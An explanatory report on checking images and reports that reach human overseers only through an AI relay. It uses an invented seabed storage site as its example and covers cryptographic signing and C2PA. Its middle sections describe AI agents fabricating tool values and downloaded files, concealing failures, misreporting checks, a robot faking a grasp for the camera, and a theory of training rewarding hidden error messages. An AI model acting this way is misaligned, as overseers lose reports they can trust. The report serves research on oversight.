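# Verifying AI-Relayed Observations When Humans Cannot Look for Themselves

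## What stands between a remote scene and the person who must judge it

An AI-relayed observation is an image, a sensor reading or a written report about a distant place that reaches people only through an AI system. Such observations matter most where people cannot easily go and look, such as the seabed, a laboratory sealed against infection or a spacecraft. If the same AI system runs the site and supplies the pictures people use to judge its work, checking the pictures is part of checking the AI. The methods for checking come from older fields such as cryptography, database security and weapons inspection, and from newer research on keeping capable AI systems honest.

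In this report, the *overseer* is the person or body that must judge the remote scene but cannot look at it directly. The *relay* is the AI system that collects, selects or describes observations for the overseer. A relay may report honestly, carelessly or deceptively. The overseer usually does not know which, so a good check should work without that knowledge.

### One picture of one cask

The rest of this report uses an invented example. A storage site on the seabed holds 1,000 sealed casks. An AI system runs the site, drives the robots that move and inspect the casks, operates the cameras, and reports to the overseer each month, with pictures, that every cask is intact.

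The picture of cask 412 in the March report went through seven stages before it reached the overseer, and something could have gone wrong at any of them.

1. The scene. A robot has carried off the cracked cask and stood an empty shell in its place, painted with the number 412.
2. Sensor placement and pointing. The cask is the real one, but the crack runs down its south side and the camera looks from the north.
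3. Capture. The floodlight is too bright, and the hairline crack disappears in the glare.
4. Processing. A filter meant to remove specks of drifting silt removes the crack as well.
5. Storage. The archive files January's picture under March.
6. Selection. The robot took forty pictures of the cask, and the relay sends the three in which no crack shows.
7. The written report. The picture shows the crack plainly, and the text beside it reads "intact".

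Several of these failures can happen without dishonesty. Glare, overly aggressive filters and misfiled pictures occur in any installation. The overseer sees only the end of the chain, so cannot tell a swapped cask from a careless sentence. Later stages also do not correct earlier errors. If a genuine photograph shows an empty shell, a faithful report on it is still wrong about the cask.

### Authentic, fresh, complete and unstaged

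An overseer wants four things from the material. *Authenticity* means the data came from the stated sensor and nobody has altered it since. *Freshness* means the sensor captured the data when the relay claims it did. *Completeness* means the relay left out nothing relevant. The fourth is the absence of *staging*, which is arranging the scene in front of a genuine sensor so that a true recording gives a false impression.

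Each of these can hold while another fails. Suppose the relay sends a genuine, unaltered picture of every cask, but all of them were taken last year. The set is authentic but stale, and it doesn't show a leak that began in the autumn. If the pictures are genuine and were taken this morning, but only 997 of the 1,000 arrive, the set is incomplete. If all 1,000 arrive, live and unaltered, but one shows the painted shell, the fault is staging. If the relay photographs the true cask today from every side and then retouches the crack, only authenticity fails.

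Authenticity also differs from truth. A relay that brightens a murky photograph has altered the data, but the result may show the cask more accurately. The four properties also don't cover everything on the list above, since they don't guarantee that the instrument was good enough to detect the crack or that the words in the report match the picture. An overseer who has the picture can check the words against it, but judging the instrument's limits takes a specialist.

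People who rent space on other people's computers met a close relative of this problem some time ago. Zhang, Dong and Wang (2018), in *Integrity Authentication for SQL Query Evaluation on Outsourced Databases*, survey ways for a client to check answers from a database host it does not trust. The client sends a query *Q* about a dataset *D*, receives a result *R*, and wants to know whether *R* = *Q*(*D*), the answer it would have got by running the query at home. The survey lists four goals: authenticity, soundness, completeness and freshness. (Freshness there means an answer from the latest version of the records.) Soundness and completeness come with exact measures:

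- precision = |*R* ∩ *Q*(*D*)| / |*R*|, the share of returned records that belong in the answer;
- recall = |*R* ∩ *Q*(*D*)| / |*Q*(*D*)|, the share of the true answer that the host returned.

Suppose the overseer asks for every archived picture that shows damage. The archive holds eight, and the relay returns six of them and nothing else. Precision is perfect (6/6), but recall is 6/8, and the overseer cannot tell from the six pictures that two are missing.

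The comparison also shows why the seabed case is harder. In the database case, the owner had the data first and could compute a short summary before handing it over, so there is a right answer to test against. At the store, the relay makes the dataset. It could return every relevant picture in the archive, for a recall of 1, and still have taken no picture of the south side of cask 412. Staging has no counterpart in the survey's list, because a database client asks about the records, not whether someone arranged the scene before they were made.

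An AI assistant can omit information without bad intent. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) analyses a mathematical model in which a human and an AI assistant want exactly the same thing, but only the human knows at the outset what that is. Each sees only part of the world. The paper calls an action of the assistant *observation-interfering* if another action would have had the same effects and the same immediate reward while leaving the human better informed. One signal is more informative than another if one could produce the second from the first without knowing the true state, as one can blur a sharp photograph without having seen the scene.

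They prove that even an assistant this friendly must sometimes interfere with what the human sees. It may have private knowledge that it can convey only by choosing what to show. It may hold something back to learn the human's preferences from what the human then chooses. Or the human may make more mistakes with full information than with less, so the assistant does better to simplify. The relay at the store might be right to cut 40,000 pictures to twelve for that last reason.

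For an overseer, the paper's more important result is that a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs about the world. Interference leaves that human more uncertain but doesn't make the beliefs systematically wrong. The overseer therefore needs to know how the relay selects what it sends. An overseer can learn a lot from twelve clean pictures if the relay always sends the twelve worst, but almost nothing if nobody knows how it chose them.

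### Hashes, signatures, certificates and nonces

Four cryptographic tools come up again and again in proposals for checking remote data. They bear mainly on authenticity and freshness.

A *hash* is a short string of fixed length that a public formula computes from a file. Changing one pixel of a picture gives a completely different string, and with a sound formula nobody can in practice find a second file that gives the same one. An overseer who holds the hash of a picture can therefore tell later whether the picture has changed. In the Merkle hash tree that Zhang and colleagues describe, each record gets a hash, and the hashes are joined in groups and hashed again until a single hash, the root, remains. For example, two neighbours *h*₁ and *h*₂ give a parent *H*(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂), where ‖ means writing one after the other. One root can fix the content of 1,000 pictures, and if the tree joins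 hashes in pairs, checking any one picture against the root takes only about ten further hashes. But a hash doesn't show who computed it, so a relay that swaps the picture can also supply a matching new hash, and the overseer can detect the swap by its hash only if they already have the old one.

A *digital signature* links a file to the holder of a particular key. The signer has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a linked public key, which anyone may have. The signer combines the hash of a file with the private key to make the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. A valid signature on the picture of cask 412 shows that something with access to the private key signed exactly this file. If the key exists only inside the camera, the signature is good evidence of where the file came from. If the relay has a copy of the key, the signature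 is little evidence of origin, because the relay could have made it.

The overseer still has to know that the public key belongs to the camera and not to a laptop. A *certificate* is meant to show this. According to LinuxSecurity's *Security Dictionary*, a public-key certificate binds a subject name to a public key value, and the issuing authority signs it. The camera's maker might issue one that ties a key to "camera 7". The overseer then has to trust the maker and the maker's own key.

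Everything certified under an issuer's key depends on that key. For example, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), Chrome is due to stop trusting issuers' keys of one type, ECDSA P-256, on March 15, 2027. Any site whose certificate traces back to such a key will need a new certificate from an issuer with a different type of key. Otherwise its visitors will get a full-page warning, even if the site's operator has done nothing wrong.

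A *nonce* helps guard against old recordings being passed off as live. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes it as a random or non-repeating value that parties include in an exchange, usually to guarantee "live data rather than replayed data". The overseer sends the camera a fresh random number, and the camera signs the picture and the number together. The signature must have been made after the overseer sent the number and before the signed picture came back, so the overseer can date the signing to within minutes. This also dates the picture only if the camera signs nothing except what its sensor has just recorded. If the camera will sign any file the relay gives it, the relay can have it sign a year-old picture of the cask with today's number.

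All of this rests on mathematical problems that people believe to be hard, and findings in 2026 have weakened that belief. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack affected no system in production. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The findings do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards from NIST, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as saying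 that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms in use. He declined to identify the algorithms, and the companies' statement does not name them, so the public does not know whether signatures are affected.

This matters for a store meant to last decades. A camera on the seabed with one signing algorithm fixed in its hardware is hard to upgrade, and once somebody can forge its signatures, new pictures from it prove little. Old pictures are more reliable evidence, provided the overseer stored them on arrival, because a forger who breaks the algorithm in 2035 could not have added a forged file to an archive that the overseer closed in 2027.

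### Three grades of relay

Even perfect cryptography would not solve the problem of the painted shell. How useful the tools are depends on what the relay controls, which differs across three arrangements.

A *report-only relay* controls only the text of its report. At the store, this would mean fixed cameras that the AI cannot move, and recordings that go straight to the overseer's own archive. The AI reviews the recordings and writes the monthly summary. It can misdescribe cask 412, but the overseer can check the recording. The overseer can't check everything this way, because the relay is used when people don't have time to watch all the recordings.

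A *selecting relay* also controls where the sensors point and which recordings go to the overseer. It can mislead even if every picture and sentence is accurate, for example by showing the scene only from the north. The overseer can no longer rely on the recordings to settle a question, because the one needed may not exist.

A *scene-controlling relay* has all of that and also controls the scene itself, including the robots, the lights and the casks. It can make the south side look right before anyone asks to see it. The store in the example, as described, has a relay of this grade.

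The grades describe an arrangement, not the AI's intelligence or goals. The owner of the store can change them by bolting the cameras down or by giving the robots to a separate operator. The grades deliberately don't specify whether the relay can get inside the camera, alter the software that processes its images, or reach its private key. That can vary within any grade, and it determines whether signed pictures mean anything.

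### The grasping robot and the SmartVault

The worry about staged scenes goes back to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which presented a way, developed with DeepMind's safety team, to train an AI system without writing down its goal. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. The system infers a scoring rule that would explain the person's choices, trains itself to score well by that rule, and produces more clips to compare. On the whole, the method worked well. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time.

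One robot was supposed to learn to grasp objects. It learned instead to hold its hand in front of the object, in the camera's line of sight, where it looked like a grasp and was not one. The episode took place in simulation, as Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, note when they cite it as a case of evaluators misreading what they saw. (Their own subject, why training on human approval can reward a good appearance over a good result, belongs to the next section.)

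The clips were authentic and recent, and they showed what was in front of the camera. But a flat image carries little information about depth, and a hand in front of a ball looks much like a hand around it. The robot could mislead the evaluators just by moving its arm, without touching the camera or writing a report. It need not have intended to deceive them, because the training rewarded whatever they approved of, and they approved of this. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easy to judge. This simple fix was possible because somebody had noticed the trick and understood it.

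In the harder version, nobody can notice. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault that exists to protect one diamond. It is full of sensors and of machinery that can act in combinations too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI operates it. One component of the AI takes the camera's view and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge whether the predicted videos look good. The AI then searches through many possible sequences and carries out one whose predicted video should look good to them.

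Some sequences that end with a diamond on the screen keep the diamond safe, while others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera. The prediction that the camera will show a diamond is accurate in every case. In this report's terms, the fake is staging and the tampered camera is a failure of authenticity. A signature made inside the camera might expose a substituted video if the AI couldn't access the key, but it would not expose a fake diamond.

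The obvious remedy is more cameras, perhaps cameras that watch each other. Christiano and colleagues favor having many independent sensors but give two reasons not to rely on sensors alone. First, the approach may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated system with a complex plan. If it does work, they write, it is "at best an empirical contingency", and they want training methods that hold up in the worst case. Second, they think it is needlessly dangerous and unstable to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. They would rather not have powerful systems searching for plans that fool people.

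The argument also applies to sending someone to look. A footnote treats a human visitor as one more sensor. In the worst case, the SmartVault, probably together with other AI systems, incapacitates the visitor and writes the visitor's report.

The alternative is to get the AI to report what it represents internally. A system that correctly predicts a diamond on screen because it is about to install a fake must in some sense represent that fake, and the problem is to train the system to answer truthfully when asked. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a related approach, which tests whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason. This report returns to such methods when it discusses using AI to read the evidence.

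The two objections to adding sensors carry different weight for the overseer of the casks. The objection that we should avoid AI systems that search for ways to fool people is advice for whoever builds the relay, and it comes late for a store that is already running. The worst-case objection sets a standard that hardly any safeguard in ordinary use would meet, including locks and audits. An overseer can reasonably accept a safeguard that works in practice without a worst-case guarantee, as long as there is some evidence about how often it fails and against what kind of relay.

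## How AI systems misreport what they observe, and why training can reward it

Several research groups have studied the last stage of the chain, the written report. Since late 2025 they have measured how often AI agents, language models that act through software tools, tell users things that never appeared in the tools' output. The agents in these studies looked up account balances, downloaded files and edited code, and none was in charge of a physical site. But the user was in much the same position as the overseer of the casks, because the agent received the tools' output and the user mostly saw what the agent wrote about it.

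### A reading that never arrived

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (*Fabrication After Tool Failure*, 2026) tested how a model replies when a tool gives it nothing usable. They wrote 1,024 requests, each for an exact value that only a tool could supply, such as a bank balance, a server's load or a sensor reading. They forced the model to call the tool and made every call return a useless result. The honest reply was that the retrieval had failed. They counted a reply as dishonest if it presented a value anyway, or if it declined but blamed an invented rule, such as a ban on viewing balances.

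The main model the researchers tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025. On the 688 requests that fell within the tool's stated purpose, 10.17% of the model's replies were dishonest when the prompt contained only the task. The rate was 14.10% when the prompt also included a typical instruction to base the answer on the value the tool returned. It was 24.67% with the standing instructions that come with CrewAI, a software package for building agents, though the researchers ran that test somewhat differently.

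The rate of misreporting depended mostly on whether the tool reported its failure. Under the prompt that averaged 14.10%, the rate was zero when the tool returned an explicit error, such as a timeout. When the tool returned the status "ok" without a usable value, the rate varied with what it returned instead: 45.3% for the word "REDACTED", 23.3% for garbled characters, 18.6% for out-of-date content, and 3.5% for a response that broke off before the value. Each of the eight kinds of failure made up an eighth of the test. A different mix would have given a different average, so 14.10% is not an estimate of how often an agent misreports in practice. Only one reply in 5,111 gave a value with a warning attached.

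Adding one short instruction cut the rate from 14.10% to 0.87%. It required the model to write a status line, OK or FAILED, before its answer, and to choose FAILED whenever the tool had returned nothing usable. Instructions that told the model to check the tool's output without giving it a label for failure only lowered the rate to 4.51% or 6.54%, depending on the wording. Sethi and colleagues conclude that ordinary prompts call for an answer and include no acceptable alternative. Adding the instruction to CrewAI's prompt also helped, though less, lowering the rate on a held-out half of the subject areas from 28.29% to 6.09%.

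This advice is easy to apply at the store. A camera that returns a black frame marked "ok" is more dangerous than one that reports a fault, and the monthly form should have a box for "no usable picture" beside "intact" and "damaged". This helps when a relay fills gaps carelessly, but it doesn't stop a relay from deliberately misreporting cask 412 as OK.

### Files that agents never opened

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks that they could not complete as asked. They compared how successful each run appeared in the final report with how successful it was. In some tasks, the agent had to answer a question from an attached file but had no working tool to open it. On average, the models failed to mention this in 62.5% of those runs, from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2.

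Agents were no better at reporting failed downloads. They did not mention the failure in 72.05% of runs when they had no download tool, and in 60.68% when the requested file did not exist online. Some also wrote a file themselves and passed it off as the download, in 22.27% of runs without the tool and 45% of runs with the nonexistent file. These figures are lenient towards the agents, because any hint that the content was synthetic counted as honesty. Behaviour also varied widely within a single model. GPT-5 always reported that the nonexistent file was missing, but did not mention the unreadable attachment in 62.5% of runs.

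In another set of tasks, the requested file was unreadable, but the same folder contained a readable file with a similar name. In 53.64% of runs, the agents answered from the wrong file without saying so. In the store example, an agent doing this would write the March report from January's pictures and not mention it.

Many tasks required answers in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list. When the researchers dropped that requirement for three of the models, the share of runs with an unreported failure fell by between 22.5 and 40 percentage points. Telling the same models not to guess and to report any problem cut the share from 64–83% to 25–50%. The status line in the other experiment had a much stronger effect. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable, but a mandatory line is probably harder to skip than general advice.

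### Newer models and real work

The most recent of these tests shows large differences between models. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 versions of everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment services. Each version included a pressure that conflicted with the user's request, such as a message that claimed authority, a threat to the agent's future use, a corrupted file or a limit on searches. An AI judge compared what the agent told the user with what the agent had seen and done by that point, looking for false claims, evasive wording and the omission of important facts the agent already had.

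| Model | Runs judged deceptive |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.84% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.45% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.98% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 14.19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.66% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 6.24% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.15% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.73% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% |

One agent had no misreports in 472 judged runs, which is good evidence that an agent can do routine work under pressure without misreporting it. A recent release date doesn't guarantee this, since Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra both came out in September 2026. The exact figures warrant caution. The tasks were designed to put agents under pressure, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. The judge reached a verdict on only 85% of GPT-6 Astra's runs. The judge was also Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the models under test, and an agent's own narration can mislead an AI judge.

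In one task, agents had to forward an email with a return label for a cabinet, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, sent it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The run with the fake label got the higher score for completing the task.

In real work the mistakes are often smaller. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines recorded sessions between software developers and AI coding agents. It classifies 339 claims that an agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Most (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. Another 45 (13.3%) misreported an observation. Of these, 11 gave wrong quantities, 13 gave false accounts of what the agent had done, and 21 misreported the results of checks.

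One agent reported that a list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14, when it had added only four and the directory held 10. Another announced "All clean" after a code checker ran. It had filtered the checker's output down to a line that said how many files the checker had read and that it had applied no fixes, and the same line can appear when the checker has found errors. A third reported that a new version of a program was running and healthy. There was a real health check behind this, but it was for the previous version. (The researchers classify this last one as misattributed evidence, a separate category with 28 claims.)

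The 13.3% is a share of the claims that users caught. A developer can catch a failed repair by running the program again, but has to go back to the records to catch a wrong count, so misreported observations may well be more common than 13.3%. Yang and colleagues checked a separate sample of 435 reports against the work records, without relying on users to notice errors, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of them. Users may miss the failures that matter most. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), a study of 73 experienced users of AI agents, found that the failures people rated as more severe were also the ones they considered harder to notice.

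### Error, unsupported assertion and deception

A false report can be an honest *error*, in which the agent misread its evidence and reported what it believed. It can also be an *unsupported assertion*, in which the agent stated something its evidence does not establish, or *strategic deception*, in which the agent said something it believed was false, or withheld what it knew, because the overseer's mistaken belief served some goal.

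Telling these apart requires knowing what the model believed when it wrote the report. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "honesty bug" for an explicit claim that conflicts with the model's own judgment at the time of reporting. A log of what happened does not show that judgment, so the paper calls the verdict inconclusive when there is a log and a false report but no evidence of what the model judged.

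By that standard, the measurements above show many unsupported assertions but very little about motive. The failed-tool experiment was designed so that the returned data could not support any answer, so every value the model gave was unsupported. Some of those replies may still have been errors, for example where the model read missing data as zero. The researchers called the replies "dishonest", which is a stronger claim than their experiment can support. The coding study compares claims with records, so it can show that a claim was false or overstated, but an agent's later admission doesn't show that it knew this when it made the claim.

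The other two studies come somewhat closer to showing what the agent knew. Guo and colleagues print logs in which an agent's own search returned "Dose found: None" shortly before the agent gave the user a specific dose, which is hard to explain as a misreading. But they also argue that an agent can do this without intending to deceive, because training favours answers that look complete and agents may treat a tool's error message as a minor glitch. In AgentDecept, Zhang and colleagues count an omission as concealment only if the agent had already come across the missing fact, and they say they judge the report rather than the agent's intent.

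None of these studies establishes strategic deception. That would take evidence such as the model's written reasoning or probes of its internal states, and both can mislead. Error, unsupported assertion and deception all leave the overseer equally wrong about cask 412, but they need different remedies. Better sensors help with error, and a box for "no usable picture" helps with unsupported assertion. Deception calls for evidence that does not pass through the relay.

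### Training on what people can see

The fake return label earned a higher score than the honest failure. Lang and colleagues show mathematically how training can favour that sort of behaviour. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind the backflip and the misleading grasp described earlier. Earlier theorists assumed that the people comparing results could see everything that happened, but Lang and colleagues examine what the system learns when those people can't.

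Let *s* be a history, meaning everything that happens in one run. Its return *G*(*s*) is the sum of the rewards along the way, which measures how good the run really was for the human. The human sees only an observation *O*(*s*), such as a log file or a set of pictures, and several histories may produce the same one. From it the human forms a belief *B*, which gives each possible history *s′* a probability. The run then appears to be worth the average return under that belief, which the paper calls the observation return:

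*G_obs*(*s*) = Σ *B*(*s′* | *O*(*s*)) · *G*(*s′*), summed over all histories *s′*.

When the human compares two runs, the more one run's apparent value exceeds the other's, the more likely the human is to prefer it. Given enough comparisons, standard training recovers *G_obs* (up to a constant) and treats it as the true return. A policy, the system's rule for choosing actions, has an average true return *J* and an average apparent return *J_obs*. Training selects for a high *J_obs*, although the human wants a high *J*.

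A run's *overestimation error* is the amount by which it looks better than it was, max(0, *G_obs* − *G*), and its *underestimation error* is the amount by which it looks worse, max(0, *G* − *G_obs*). The paper uses these to define two ways a policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy.

- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher *J_obs*. It looks better partly because the human is more mistaken about it.
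- *Overjustification*: the policy has a lower average underestimation error and a lower *J*. It gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. The paper compares this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done and leaves no time to plan the next step.

The main theorem assumes that the observations contain no randomness, so the same state always looks the same. It also assumes that the truly best policy does not maximize *J_obs*, and that the policy that maximizes *J_obs* is not truly best. Under these conditions, the policy that training selects must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly best one.

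For any policy, *J_obs* − *J* equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The selected policy has a higher *J_obs* and a lower *J* than the truly best policy, so this difference is larger for the selected policy. It must therefore have more overestimation, which is deceptive inflation, or less underestimation, which is overjustification.

As with the grasping robot, none of this requires an intent to deceive. The theorem does not give the size of the effect, which depends on the rewards and on what the human believes.

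### The hidden error message

The paper works through a small example in which an agent has to install a graphics driver and then decide whether to try installing a program called CUDA. The human sees only a log. Installing the driver earns 1 point, and installing CUDA earns another 10, but a failed CUDA attempt loses 5. The agent can try CUDA with normal logging or with a command that suppresses error messages. If it suppresses them and the installation fails, the human loses a further *r* points because nobody knows about the failure.

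A log that mentions only the driver is ambiguous. The agent may have stopped there, for a return of 1, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the error, for a return of 1 − 5 − *r*. Let *q* be the probability that the human assigns to the hidden failure, and *p* the probability that the CUDA installation works.

When *p* = 0.5, *q* = 0.5 and *r* = 1, half the runs with normal logging are worth 11 and half are worth −4. The human can tell them apart, so *J* = *J_obs* = 3.5. If the agent hides errors, the failed runs are worth −5 and *J* drops to 3.0. But the human can't tell what the short log means, and values it at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. That makes *J_obs* = 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, so training selects the policy that hides errors. The human overvalues each failed run by 3 points, and half the runs fail, so the average overestimation error is 1.5.

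More suspicion would help here. Hiding beats normal logging only while *q* < 5/(5 + *r*), which is 5/6 in this case. Above that threshold, the human values the short log at less than −4, the value of an openly reported failure, so the agent does better to report.

Suspicion also has a downside, though. Suppose CUDA will probably fail (*p* = 0.1) and the human is very suspicious (*q* = 0.9). The best choice is then to install the driver and stop.

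| Policy | *J*, when *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.5 | *J_obs* | *J*, when *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.9 | *J_obs* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install driver, then stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the second setting, an agent that stops early leaves a short log, which makes it look as if it is hiding something. Training therefore favors attempting an installation that will probably fail and logging all of it, because the full log makes the agent look honest. This is overjustification, and it leaves the human 3.5 points worse off. At the store, a missing picture of cask 412 corresponds to the short log. The relay gains by leaving out pictures that show problems if the overseer is too relaxed about missing ones. But if the overseer treats every gap as a cover-up, the relay may learn to have its robots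 take photographs when they should be mending seals.

Lang and colleagues also trained a small system on the choices of a simulated human, and it switched between hiding and logging at the threshold they had calculated. They then tried to fix this by giving the training procedure an exact model of what the human could see and believe. The system learned the best policy in three of their four test cases, but still failed in the first one above, where *p* and *q* are both 0.5. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the human's choices cannot show how much each kind of success is worth. A learner may therefore wrongly conclude that success with errors suppressed is better.

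In the model, observations depend only on the state of the world. An agent can change what the human sees by changing the world, as the grasping robot did when it moved its arm, but it cannot tell the human how things went. The authors mention an AI that manages someone's money and assures them that the money is growing, but they leave this case out of the model. The theory therefore covers the relay's pictures of the casks and any scenes it stages, but not its monthly summary. The summary would probably make things worse, since writing "intact" takes the relay no effort, but the theorem does not prove this.

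The other limit is that the gap between *J_obs* and *J* disappears if the human knows the system's policy exactly and reasons perfectly about how the world works. Such a human could work out the policy's average return without observing anything. The paper calls this case unrealistic, and nobody knows a large language model's policy exactly. Partial knowledge may still help. A human who knew that the agent always suppresses error messages would set *q* to 1 in the first setting, and the agent would no longer gain by hiding them.

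### When a well-meaning assistant hides things

An assistant can also have reasons to withhold something that don't come from training on human approval. In the model of Emmons and colleagues, the assistant has exactly the same goal as the human. In one of their examples, which reverses the hidden-error story, logging is off on a remote machine, and the assistant can turn it on before trying to install CUDA, which succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the human should skip it and get 0. With a log, the human runs it only after a success and gets 0.5 on average, so the best assistant turns logging on. More generally, they prove that if the assistant observes nothing the human can't, at least one optimal pair of strategies involves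 no interference.

An assistant with private knowledge can have a good reason to interfere with what the human sees. Suppose the human asks for a list of available versions of CUDA, and only the assistant knows which of them work with the other software on the machine. If all it can do is remove entries from the list, it should remove the incompatible ones. If it can also send messages, it can tell the human which versions work instead. The paper proves that if communication with the human is unlimited and takes no effort, the assistant can always do as well without interfering. The paper cautions that real messages take time to read and that people may misunderstand them.

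As with the twelve clean pictures, it matters whether the human knows how the assistant chose. A human who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. The paper also defines interference over the assistant's whole policy, so that this knowledge counts, and shows that under this definition there is always a best pair of strategies with no interference.

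An assistant can also have an incentive to misreport what it observes when doing so helps it learn what the human prefers. In the paper's example, a human picks one of two computers for a job. The human cares a lot about whether a machine is built for graphics processors and only a little about the brand of its ordinary processor. Both machines are of the ordinary kind, so an honest display would teach the assistant only about brand preferences. If the assistant falsely shows one of them as a graphics machine, the human's choice reveals the stronger preference, which the assistant can use in later decisions. In the model, this benefits the human, even though the display is false. Two-way communication removes this incentive because the human can tell the assistant what they prefer.

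The last incentive comes from human error, and it can exist even when neither side has private information. Suppose one of two settings for a command is better, by either 1 point or 7, with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact difference, and a short summary says only which setting is better. In the model, people choose correctly more often when more seems to be at stake. Readers of the summary expect a gain of 4 and choose correctly about 98% of the time, for an average of 3.93 points. Readers of the manual almost never go wrong when the difference is 7, but they choose correctly only 73% of the time when it is 1. They average 3.86 points, so the assistant does slightly better by showing the summary.

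The paper also simulates a game in which a human picks one of five products and the assistant can hide some of them. When the assistant knew nothing that the human didn't, each product it hid made the result worse. The more private knowledge it had, the more useful hiding products became. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant got the best result by hiding four of the five products, in effect making the choice itself.

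Since all of this assumes shared goals, it can't show that a particular relay is benign. A relay might leave out a picture of cask 412 to save the overseer time, or because it has learned to hide cracks. But the overseer can remove most of the good reasons for leaving things out by requiring the relay to deliver every picture to an archive and letting it add notes about which ones deserve attention. The relay can then share what it knows and save the overseer time without withholding anything, so a gap in the archive is much harder to explain innocently.

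## Signing images and sensor readings at the moment of capture

An archive of every picture is useful only if the pictures are real, and at the store they reach the archive through the relay. With *signed capture*, the camera attaches a digital signature to each picture at or near the moment of recording, so the relay can't alter the picture without invalidating the signature.

Camera makers have taken two main approaches. Rechsteiner (2026), in *«Apple Reference Image»*, lists Leica, Sony, Nikon and Google among the companies that follow an open industry standard. Apple introduced its own system in September 2026. The approaches differ in how early the camera signs and whose signature the overseer checks.

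### C2PA Content Credentials

The open standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. A *Content Credential* is a signed record of a file's *provenance*, meaning where the file came from and what was done to it. Version 2.3 of the technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, dates from December 2025, and version 2.4 followed in April 2026. A camera that follows the standard would handle the picture of cask 412 like this:

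1. It writes *assertions*, which are statements about the picture, such as the camera model and the settings.
2. It computes a hash of the picture and includes that among the assertions. This is the *hard binding*, which ties the record to one particular file.
3. It lists the assertions in a *claim* and signs the claim with its private key.
4. It packs the assertions, the claim and the signature into a *manifest* and embeds this in the picture file, along with its certificate.
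5. It may also ask an outside time-stamping authority to certify when the signature existed.

Each later edit in compatible software adds another manifest and keeps the earlier ones.

The overseer's checking software, called a validator, recomputes the hash and checks the signature. It then checks whether the camera's certificate is trustworthy. An issuer signed that certificate, and a larger issuer may have signed the first issuer's own certificate. The validator follows this chain until it reaches an issuer it already trusts. C2PA maintains a *trust list* of such issuers and a separate one for time-stamping authorities. Any organization that runs a certificate authority and meets C2PA's certificate policy can join, according to C2PA (2025).

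A public trust list is too broad for the store, because the relay could send a picture from any certified camera in the world. But a validator may also keep a private list of individual certificates, and C2PA's security guidance allows validators built for a limited set of sources to trust only those sources. The overseer could record the certificates of the store's cameras before installation and accept only those.

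If a key leaks, the issuer can revoke its certificate. Before signing, the camera should request the certificate's current status from the issuer's status service and attach the response to the manifest. C2PA bars the older method of downloading a list of all revoked certificates, because these lists can be large. But validators don't have to check for revocation, and a validator that skips the check reports this as information, not as a failure.

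A valid credential from a trusted signer therefore proves that a device or program holding a certified key signed this hash and these statements, and that nobody has since changed the protected parts of the file, but not that the statements are true. According to C2PA's explainer, the signer vouches only for the assertions listed as "created", not for those listed as "gathered". The history can also be incomplete. If the relay crops out a crack with software that ignores credentials, then opens the result in software that writes them, the new signer implicitly vouches for the crop.

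### Weak points in the standard

Outside researchers have found problems even with these limited guarantees. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) analyses the specification, several validators and C2PA's programme for certifying products, and concludes that the system should not yet be relied on for high-stakes uses such as legal evidence. C2PA adopted some of the researchers' suggestions in version 2.3, but the researchers say version 2.4 addresses none of their remaining concerns.

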